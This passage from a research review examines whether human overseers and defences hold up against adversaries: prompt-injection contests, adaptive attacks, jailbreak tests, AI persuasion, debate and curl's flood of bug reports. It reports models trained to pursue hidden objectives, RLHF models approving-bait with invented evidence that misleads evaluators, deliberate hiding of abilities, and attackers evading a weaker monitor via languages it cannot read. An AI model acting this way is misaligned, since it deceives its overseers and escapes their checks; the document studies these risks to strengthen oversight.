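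That result sounds like a rout, but other counts from the same contest give a different impression:

| What is counted | Successes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences that failed at least once | 44 | 44 | 100% |
| Pairings of an attacking team and a defence with at least one success | 610 | 1,186 | 51% |
| Conversations that revealed the secret | 5,461 | 137,063 | 4% |

Each defence faced about 3,100 conversations on average. If a defence stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts and each attempt were independent, it would still have a 96 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,100 attempts. Knowing that a defence was bypassed at least once is therefore not enough to tell whether it was poor or very good.

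The 4 per cent figure, by contrast, understates the danger from a persistent attacker. Teams averaged 116 conversations with each defence they attacked, many of them for practice. The middle figure is the most useful to a defender because it measures how often a team that attacked a particular defence eventually succeeded. But teams chose which defences to attack and may have avoided the ones that looked hardest.

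The count that matters depends on how much damage one success does. A single leak is enough to lose a secret, while a set of 10,000 labels is still usable with one mistake. But if the attacker can repeat the trick that caused the mistake, one success could lead to hundreds of wrong labels. The defender then needs to notice and respond, which the frozen defences could not do.

Freezing the defences gave every attacker the same targets, so the organisers could rank both sides fairly, but it also meant that only the attackers could learn. Debenedetti and colleagues remark that an attacker can keep trying until a filter fails, while the defender can't constantly update the filter. The contest therefore measured how well people could prepare for attacks they had not yet seen. Tensor Trust, by contrast, let people respond to attacks they had already suffered, which is easier.

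The attackers also benefited from having been defenders. They often assumed that other teams had built defences like their own, and they were often right. Two of the three teams with the best defences were also among the three best attacking teams.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers who publish a defence usually report how often attacks get past it, but that rate depends heavily on whether the attacker has adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

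One defence had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attack on the same kind of task succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Against another defence, an automated attacker succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no information about how it worked and 95 per cent of the time with full information. Keeping the design secret helped that defence a little, but the attacker's ability to learn from failed attempts mattered much more.

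Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who together beat every challenge. On a selected set of challenges, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the participants collectively. Human attackers in late 2025 could therefore still find weaknesses that this search missed. But the comparison is between a single method and the combined efforts of a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search.

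These results count against the 12 defences, but they don't measure how hard the defences were to break, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and tested only whether a defence could fail. OpenAI's test with paid workers is more useful on that point because it counted attempts per success. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the designers of the defences also couldn't respond to the new attacks, so the results don't show how well a defender who kept revising would have done.

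Nasr and colleagues found that training models on fixed collections of attacks gave little or no protection against new ones. They point out that in image recognition, only training against attacks that keep adapting to the model has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. This supports repeated rounds of adversarial training over a single round of data collection.

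### Counting attackers instead of attacks

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. The security company Lakera built the game and its defences, so the human defenders are the game's designers. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran a version of the game in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. They randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application, such as a general assistant or a tool for summarising text. Players who got past the early levels faced three defences in random order. Those who beat all three faced a combination of them.

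The players who reached the combined defence had already beaten its parts separately. Depending on the application, between 2.9 and 6.4 per cent of them got past it. By the standard of "bypassed at least once", the defence failed, as did all 44 in the SaTML contest, even though it stopped more than nine in ten of these players. There was no cash prize, so some of those who didn't get past it may have lost interest.

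The combination worked because each defence caught some attacks that the others missed. When Pfister and colleagues sent the last prompt from each session to the three defences separately, all three blocked the same attack only 14.5 per cent of the time.

Pfister and colleagues also considered an adaptive defence, which ends a session after flagging three messages. Applied to the recorded attacks, this rule stopped 75 per cent of those that had got past all the fixed defences. It limits how much an attacker can learn from repeated failure. If the defence flags half of an attacker's messages, the attacker gets an average of three unflagged messages before the session ends. But the players in the recorded data didn't know about the rule. In a real system, an attacker might respond by opening a new account, and the rule would then depend on verified identities.

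This protection makes the system worse for ordinary users. If a defence wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless messages, a user who sends 20 messages has a 7.5 per cent chance of receiving three flags and losing the session. Pfister and colleagues also found that when they gave a model strict instructions to protect the password, its answers to ordinary requests became noticeably shorter, even when it didn't refuse. A developer who counted only refusals would have missed this change.

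Success rates also depend on who counts as an attacker. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 98 per cent of active players in a ten-day contest solved the first of its 11 challenges, and 34 per cent solved the last. They counted players as active only if they had solved at least one challenge, so the rate for the easiest challenge was almost bound to be close to 100 per cent. Among everyone who registered, 42 per cent solved that challenge.

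### Searching for a hidden flaw

An auditing game reverses the usual order. The red team first trains a flaw into a model, and the blue team then has to identify it. This resembles an overseer's problem more than guarding a password does, because the model may behave well in most conversations and nobody tells the blue team when it has missed something.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game Anthropic ran in 2025. The red team trained a model to predict which answers reward models would score highly and to give those answers, even when users wouldn't want them. Four blue teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed to find the objective.

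The result suggests that people with enough access can find a deliberately hidden flaw. But there were only four teams, and the fourth team's failure might partly reflect its skill or choice of approach. Blue teams did worse in some later auditing games, including one in which they had to identify models that were deliberately hiding their abilities.

### What the rules gave each side

The contests differ in their tasks, models and players, so their success rates don't form a ranking of defenders. Their rules are easier to compare:

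| Contest | Who moves last | What defenders can see | How quickly they can revise | What they lose when beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust | Either side | Every attack on their account, with the result | At any time | 5 or 10 per cent of a virtual balance |
| SaTML | Attackers | The scores, but not the attacks while the contest is running | Not at all | 15 per cent of the defence's value in the ranking for each team that breaks it |
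| Tests by Nasr and colleagues | Attackers | Nothing during the tests | Not at all | Their claim to a low success rate for attackers |
| Gandalf experiment | Attackers | Lakera records every prompt | Not during the experiment | Nothing, and the player advances a level |
| Anthropic's auditing game | Defenders | The model's answers and, for three teams, its internals and training data | They don't defend, but can change how they search | Only the game |

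The defenders did best where they could act after seeing what the attacker had done, because they then had to deal only with the attack actually used. But moving last helps only if the defender can see enough, and the fourth team in the auditing game lost despite moving last.

Speed matters more as attackers become automated. In Tensor Trust, half of the owners' revisions came within about three hours of the breach. That was fast enough to help against other people, who also have to sleep and work, but a program could try thousands of variations in that time. People could instead set the system's response in advance, as with the rule that ends a session after three flags, and let a machine apply it. They would then rely on the machine to recognise an attack.

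None of these contests took real money from a defender, so they offer little evidence about how people behave when they are losing their own money. Tensor Trust comes closest, but it limits losses by taking only a share of the balance in each breach and locking the breached account for up to an hour. Even so, an owner who sleeps for eight hours while an attacker breaks in once an hour and takes 10 per cent each time will wake up to 43 per cent of the original balance, however well they repair their defences when awake.

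## Experiments on whether human judgement holds under pressure

In the contests with human defenders, a leaked password or an "access granted" message showed that an attack had worked. An attack on an overseer's judgement leaves no such sign, but researchers can measure how often one succeeds by asking people questions whose answers the researchers already know, or by recording how far an opponent shifts people's choices.

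### Steering people without lying to them

An attacker can influence people only by choosing what they see and when they see it. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's next choice in a simple task from their earlier choices and the results. They then trained an adversary against this network before testing it on real people. An attacker with a record of an overseer's past labels could prepare in the same way, and the overseer would never see the failed attempts.

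In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary had to put exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so neither was better overall, yet people chose its target square 70 per cent of the time. It put the other square's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to choose that square, so they rarely found those rewards.

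In another task, people had to press a key for a common shape and do nothing for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 shapes and couldn't see how people responded. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. The experimenters tripled whatever a person invested, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to keep as much as possible gave back a lot in the early rounds, then much less, and nothing in the final round.

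These tactics would also work on people who label data. A red team that controls the queue could save its misleading letters for the end of a shift, and a prompt-writer could earn trust with good submissions before sending bad ones. Shuffling the queue and hiding the writers' names would prevent most of this. The tasks were also very simple, and the tactics transferred poorly. An adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained against a standard learning algorithm got their simulated person to make the target choice only 58 per cent of the time.

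### Wrong answers that people approve

Most overseers judge text, which gives an opponent many more ways to mislead them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to score well with a reward model, also teaches the model to get people to accept wrong answers.

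Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They had the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. They earned $3 for a correct choice and $1.50 for a wrong one. Another ten people, all students who knew Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

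| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

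The training barely improved the models' accuracy, and the evaluators hadn't become lazier. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. But the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

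The evaluators in the first row were less accurate than random guessing. If about half the answers they saw were right, they must have rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, and no penalty based on such verdicts can deter cheating.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious flaws in the training. In the reading task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length. Between 86 and 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still learn to give answers that sounded correct.

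Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy then rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. They tested only the second row of the table and didn't repeat the human part of the study. In the programming task, they found that the code had truncated about a third of the prompts.

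The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The critique is convincing about ordinary training, so the table shouldn't be read as a measure of what RLHF usually does. But the human verdicts matter because they show what can happen after a model has learned to please a judge who can't check its answers. As models take on harder work, more overseers may be unable to check answers, even with all the relevant documents.

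In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the same passages without a time limit. This is a more hopeful detail, because it means the questions were within human ability. The evaluators who approved wrong answers lacked time or were misled by an argument they were shown, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

### Persuaders who beat debating champions

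Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive current models and skilled people are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

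| Persuader | Preparation and reward | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the topics, and a top prize of £1,000 | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | £24 an hour, about £8 a conversation, and the same top prize | 7.2 |
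| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, a say in the topics, eight paid hours of research, about £8.50 a conversation, and the same top prize | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Eight more hours of practice against the AI and review of their own transcripts | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | – | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | – | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average. Of the people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the persuaders' group.

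In another experiment, eighteen canvassers tried to persuade people to give Save the Children some of a real £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They raised the average donation by about 7p, while the AI raised it by 21p.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to how much information it provides. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and length, it made only about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether they felt the partner had "lied or made things up".

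### From the public to paid judges

The people in these conversations had no reason to resist persuasion, because a policy proposal has no correct answer and their pay didn't depend on their conclusions. An overseer, by contrast, has a standard to apply and can stop reading an argument that seems irrelevant to it. A 13-point shift in opinion therefore can't be converted into an error rate for labels, and a champion debater's defeat doesn't show how well a trained judge would resist the same AI.

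A judge would still struggle with the volume of claims. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds. At two minutes per claim, checking a single conversation would take about an hour and a quarter. Developers who run a contest can limit the length and speed of arguments, and the experiment suggests that this would help. The AI could still do harm, since even the limited version was as persuasive as a coached champion.

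Short-lived persuasion is also a greater risk for labels than for opinions, because an overseer's verdict normally goes into the data at once, when the effect is strongest. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Asking overseers for a second verdict after a delay might catch some mistakes, but the follow-up came too late to show whether a day or a week would be long enough.

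The evidence on whether checking sources protects people from wrong answers is discouraging. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. A second group, which had research guidance from the same model, also grew more confident. GPT-4 wasn't trying to deceive anyone, so an adversary that expected people to search might mislead them more, for example by citing real pages that seem to support a false claim.

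Paying people more for good judgement may not solve this either. Wen and colleagues' readers earned twice as much for a right verdict and still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers. In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, telling people about a possible £6 bonus did not significantly change their accuracy. But the bonus depended on whether the model they had questioned became more accurate by imitating their questioning, a less direct reward than payment for right answers.

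### Debate when the judge lacks a document

Judges might do better with help from a second AI that argues the other side. Most early trials of debate gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues let only the debaters read a text. People judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer that may be right or wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as the experts and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate as the adviser got stronger, because they agreed with it more often even when it was wrong.

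These are good results for debate, but they combine two kinds of help, supplying facts and explaining them. Suppose an overseer of the savings letter can't open the fund's accounts, but two debaters can. The debaters will quote different parts, and the honest one can point to the 12 per cent loss. If the overseer has the accounts but can't work out what a fall in "net asset value per unit" means for a teacher's savings, a quotation is much less useful. The overseer needs an explanation, and the dishonest debater can offer a false one.

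Trials with hidden documents mainly measure the first kind of help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments, with language models as judges, in which debate didn't consistently beat answering the question directly when there was no hidden document. The earliest trials had found no gain from short debates even when there was a hidden document.

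People can also have knowledge that the AI lacks. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. They suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This works while people know things that models don't, but that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

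Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer themselves, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants questioned an AI about four of them, knowing that it was usually right. The AI had already answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before talking to it and 71 per cent afterwards, still below the AI's 75 per cent.

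Participants did much worse than average when the AI's advance answer was wrong. They ended up right on only 72 of those 192 occasions, or 38 per cent, compared with about 82 per cent on the other questions. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant didn't have to catch a mistake.

Half the participants also read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Reading the arguments could be more useful in a red-team contest than the overall result suggests, because an attacker sends bad answers on purpose. But these participants' stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

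### Debate against a more capable opponent

Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges and no hidden document. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated subjects that included supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges had no expertise in these subjects. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns on each side, and chose again. The researchers selected judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject.

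The share of judges who were right rose from 41 to 58 per cent after the debate, but fell from 51 to 49 per cent with a single adviser. This is the most direct evidence that people can benefit from debate between systems that know more than they do, even without a hidden document. But the gain probably overstates the effect, because the judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Another group, who later discussed the question together, rose from 52 to 63 per cent after reading the debates, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

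When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65 per cent of the time, more often than individual judges. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before the judges talked and 62 per cent afterwards.

Their tests with language models as judges suggest why discussion could even do harm. In three-judge panels made from copies of one model, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 26 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 18 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 19 and 26 per cent, so judges in the minority were more likely to move to the right answer than away from it. A lone reviewer who spots the trick in the savings letter might therefore do better to vote before hearing from colleagues, but the experiments with people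 didn't measure how often such a reviewer gives way.

Developers could also keep only the verdicts that judges are confident about. Judges stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in only 28 per cent of verdicts, and 75 per cent of those were right. To collect 1,000 labels this way, developers would need about 3,600 verdicts, and around 250 of the labels would still be wrong. This 25 per cent error rate is far above the 2 per cent limit suggested earlier for keeping pace.

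A judge this weak could still be useful for training, as long as they are right more than half the time. With the drift penalty that Paulus and colleagues used in AdvGame, a judge who prefers the right answer in 57.6 per cent of comparisons would produce a model that gives about 21 right answers for every wrong one. A judge who is wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, as Wen and colleagues' readers were after RLHF in one version of the reading task, would produce a model that gives about 31 wrong answers for every right one. Both figures assume that the judge's error rate is the same on every question.

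Carro and colleagues' setup favoured honesty in some ways that an attacker would try to remove. One debater always defended the truth, and both had to follow a consistent line of argument. The debaters also received instructions but were not trained against human judges. A model trained on thousands of human verdicts might learn which false arguments persuade judges, much as the adversaries in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments learned from records of people's choices.

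### AI critics for human reviewers

A critic is a simpler form of help than a debate because it only has to point out possible errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, so using several critics caught 22 errors that the best one missed.

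Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is a worrying weakness for alignment data. The first version of the savings letter was misleading only because it left out the loss, so a critic that checks each sentence would find nothing false in it. An overseer could ask the critic to list what an honest letter must include, then look for what is missing, but Litvak's test doesn't show how well this would work.

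The study also didn't count false alarms. A system that flagged every sentence could find all the planted errors and still be useless to a human reviewer. With 20 warnings per letter, only one of which mattered, a reviewer reading 40 letters in a morning would have to consider 800 warnings to find the 40 that mattered.

In comments from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), several scientists who compared human and AI reviews of real papers praised the AI reviewers for examining the code behind a paper and finding places where it didn't match the text. One thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI surpassed them only in checking the code. This kind of help would suit an overseer well, because an overseer who knows where two documents disagree can check both passages without having to trust the critic.

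Both studies measured the quality of the AI's reviews, but not whether those reviews improved a person's verdict. In 2024, Wen and colleagues made the related criticism that most earlier work on assistance had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that catches ordinary mistakes could do much worse when another model has learned to hide its mistakes.

### Where people's judgement held

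The experiments measured different things, so the last column of the table isn't a ranking of the judges. Comparing the resources each group had is more useful.

| Study and task | Judge | Time allowed | Opponent | Access to the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, key-pressing | Online workers | A quick response to each shape | Adversary trained on simulated people | A clear rule and a visible shape | About 3% errors, up from just under 3% |
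| Wen and colleagues, reading | Experienced readers | 3 minutes | Small model trained with a reward model | The full passage | 65–70% of wrong answers approved |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Student programmers | 10 minutes | Small model trained to pass easy tests | The program, and tests they wrote | 48% of wrong programs approved |
| Recchia and colleagues, questioning an AI | Online participants | No fixed limit, typically about 7 minutes a question | An AI that was usually right | Only what they knew or could get from the AI | 29% errors overall, 62% when the AI's advance answer was wrong |
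| Carro and colleagues, debate | Non-experts | Long enough to read up to 600 words | Two copies of a much more capable model, one defending the truth | The two sides' arguments | 42% errors |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | Non-experts | A short exchange | The same model, arguing for one answer | The adviser's arguments and replies | 51% errors |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy discussion | Members of the public | Typically 14 minutes | Leading AI models | No correct answer | Opinions moved about 13 points |

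Errors were rare only in the key-pressing task, where the right response was obvious. The adversary increased them by almost a quarter, but this was only about two extra errors in 350 responses. A clear rule limits what an opponent can achieve by controlling the order or timing of the work, though it doesn't make an overseer immune to pressure. This favours questions such as "Does the first line give the loss?" over "Is this letter honest?", even though some dishonest letters would pass the narrower test.

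For broader questions, the most promising conditions are enough time to read the source, an opposing argument, and independent votes. The evidence for each comes from a different experiment, and none of these experiments combined all three. A useful next experiment would repeat Wen and colleagues' reading task with an hour for each passage, a critic for each answer, and several judges who couldn't confer. If the judges still approved most of the wrong answers, lack of time would no longer be a good explanation.

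None of the studies followed judges who learned from their mistakes while their opponents did the same. Hackenburg and colleagues coached the persuaders but didn't train listeners to resist. In Tensor Trust, defenders improved after seeing the attacks that had beaten them. Overseers might also improve if they regularly saw the wrong answers they had approved, but someone would first have to identify those answers, which becomes harder as the opponent gets better.

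Experiments on training labels also lack human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a debate gives a better training reward than an adviser or the answer alone, but its judge is a language model. The trials with people don't train a model on the verdicts, so they don't show what a model would learn from them or how convincing its next wrong answer would be.

The judges also had little to lose. In the study by Wen and colleagues, readers missed out on $1.50 for a wrong verdict, and nobody put up their own money. People risking their own money might check more carefully, or they might become cautious and vote for whatever they expected the other judges to choose.

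## Bounties, labelling work and staking networks in practice

People who run bounties, label data or stake tokens for a living have more to lose than the judges in those experiments, who risked at most a bonus. Their programmes also run for years, so attackers and defenders have time to adapt. But there are no known correct answers to check decisions against, nobody runs the same programme twice under different rules, and most of the figures come from the organisations involved.

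### How long experts take to beat a safeguard

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, sums up two years of tests in which the institute's experts posed as attackers. For every system whose safeguards they tested, they found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a wide range of requests the model should refuse. The answers they extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

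The Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. On the second, an expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new attack. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two unnamed systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute found that jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find. Some recent systems still failed against basic attacks that anyone can look up, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The two times also measure different tasks, since looking up a known attack is easier than devising one. Once someone spends seven hours devising a new attack, others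 can reuse it in minutes until the developer finds and blocks it.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. The Institute found that models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The Institute attributes the strength of a safeguard mostly to the effort a company puts into it. A more capable model can be easier to attack if a weaker model monitors it, because the attacker can talk to the main model in a language or code that the monitor doesn't understand. Ball and colleagues' proof about weak filters relied on the same kind of gap between the filter and the model.

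Expert hours are a good measure of difficulty while experts do the attacking. If 100 copies of an automated attacker could split seven hours of searching evenly, they would finish in about four minutes. The Institute's figures don't show how close machines are to replacing its experts. In the neighbouring field of finding flaws in ordinary software, machines took over much of the work within about two years.

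### The end of curl's bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From 2019 its maintainers ran a bounty through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that it would stop at the end of January 2026. Stenberg founded curl and is still one of its lead developers.

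The bounty had worked well for years. By Stenberg's count, it paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. In earlier years, somewhat more than 15 per cent of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent, as people sent in long, plausible reports, written by language models, about flaws that didn't exist. The maintainers had to read each one closely enough to establish that it was wrong, and Stenberg says this took a serious mental toll on them.

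If a machine-written report had a 2 per cent chance of earning $1,150, its sender could expect $23 for a few minutes of work and would lose almost nothing if the report was rubbish. In the inspection game, when cheats risk no penalty, a reviewer has to catch every one of them to deter cheating. The maintainers spent their own time catching nearly all of the bad reports, but it was still worth sending another. They banned and publicly mocked the worst offenders, but anyone can open another account.

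People suggested charging a small fee for each report, which would have worked like the deposits and stakes in blockchain disputes. Stenberg rejected the fee and removed the reward instead, which was simpler, because international payments and refunds would have created more work and a fee would have put off some people with genuine findings.

The role of money is less clear. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that also paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports they received had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. If payment alone attracted junk reports, those projects should have seen the same increase. Stenberg still suspects that money largely explains the problem, but doesn't know why curl was affected more than others.

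### When the good reports arrived

Reports dropped sharply after the bounty ended. But the maintainers had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so the drop could have come from either change. They found GitHub's reporting tools unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the payments.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports had stopped being a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, most were very good, and they were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. When a reader asked what curl had done to bring this about, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Some machine-assisted reports had been useful even during the junk period. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, relays that Stenberg already knew then of more than a hundred that had led to corrections.

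By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg's rounded figures allow a rough comparison, with the number of reports in 2024 set to 100:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | About 225 | About 450 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 15–16% | Under 5% | 15–16% or slightly more |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | About 15 | Under 11 | About 70 |
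| Other reports | About 85 | At least 214 | About 380 |

In 2025, the maintainers read more than twice as many reports as the year before and probably learned of fewer real flaws. In 2026, they learned of several times as many real flaws, and the pressure on them got worse. True reports take more work than false ones, which need no further attention once someone has shown that they are false. When a report is true, Stenberg has to confirm the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss all this with the person who found it. Many of the reports that don't describe a vulnerability describe an ordinary bug, so they also create work.

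Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that he was now spending almost all his working time on this queue, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He could have ignored the reports, but he felt responsible for software that runs on so many devices. Every vulnerability found in the last few years had been of low or medium severity, and the most recent serious one dated from October 2023. Mythos, a leading Anthropic model, found just one minor problem in its first scan of the code.

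The reports that came closest to exhausting curl's maintainers were mostly honest and accurate, so people could use up the maintainers' time without deceiving them or beating them in an argument. Systems for producing alignment data can be overloaded in the same way, and filters against bad submissions won't help once most submissions are good. If a red team of models reports 10,000 genuine failures a day and each needs a person to write the intended answer, the blue team falls behind even if it never makes a mistake.

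### A month without reports

*curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that curl's maintainers would take no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. They also delayed their next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up.

Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls the pause on vulnerability reports possibly curl's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days, worked on features they had neglected and took holidays. One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. The rules for organisations that assign official numbers to vulnerabilities required curl to respond to some critical ones within 72 hours, but no such case came up. No worried company bought a support contract to get round the pause.

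Nobody knows yet whether the month helped attackers, who could have run the same tools and kept what they found. Reports that people held back may also arrive at once, with many duplicates. These are one project's impressions of its own workload, and HackerOne's comparison suggests that curl was unusual, at least in 2025. But when Stenberg asked other open-source developers whether they saw the same rise in good reports, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did, though he calls the poll unscientific.

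The curl maintainers could stop because no report changes the software until they act on it. Overseers of alignment data have the same protection if a submission stays out of the data until someone approves it. They lose that protection if submissions go in automatically after a deadline, or if a player who doesn't reply in time loses, as in the blockchain disputes. An overseer with tokens at stake may also have to keep working to keep their standing. Aurelius, for instance, counts participation rate when it rates its judges.

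### Labels that people didn't write

Overseers who can't keep up can save time by letting a language model do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues hired crowdworkers to summarise texts for *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), and estimated that around 30 per cent used a language model when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The summaries produced with a model were good, but more alike than those produced without one.

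The figure is an estimate, because workers don't usually admit to using a chatbot and software that detects machine-written text makes mistakes. It also covers only one kind of task, at a time when models were much weaker. The share could be higher today, or lower in tasks where workers click on the better of two answers, since clicking is quicker than pasting the answers into a chatbot. Companies that sell human labels have little reason to publish what they find.

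Similar answers are a problem because a panel is only useful if its members make different mistakes. Suppose five people judge a letter, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and a majority decides. If they judge independently, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. Now let some of them pass on the verdict of one language model, which is also right 80 per cent of the time:

| Reviewers who use the same model | Majority right on ordinary letters | Majority right on a letter that fools the model |
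|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% |
| Two of five | 90% | 51% |
| Three of five | 80% | 0% |

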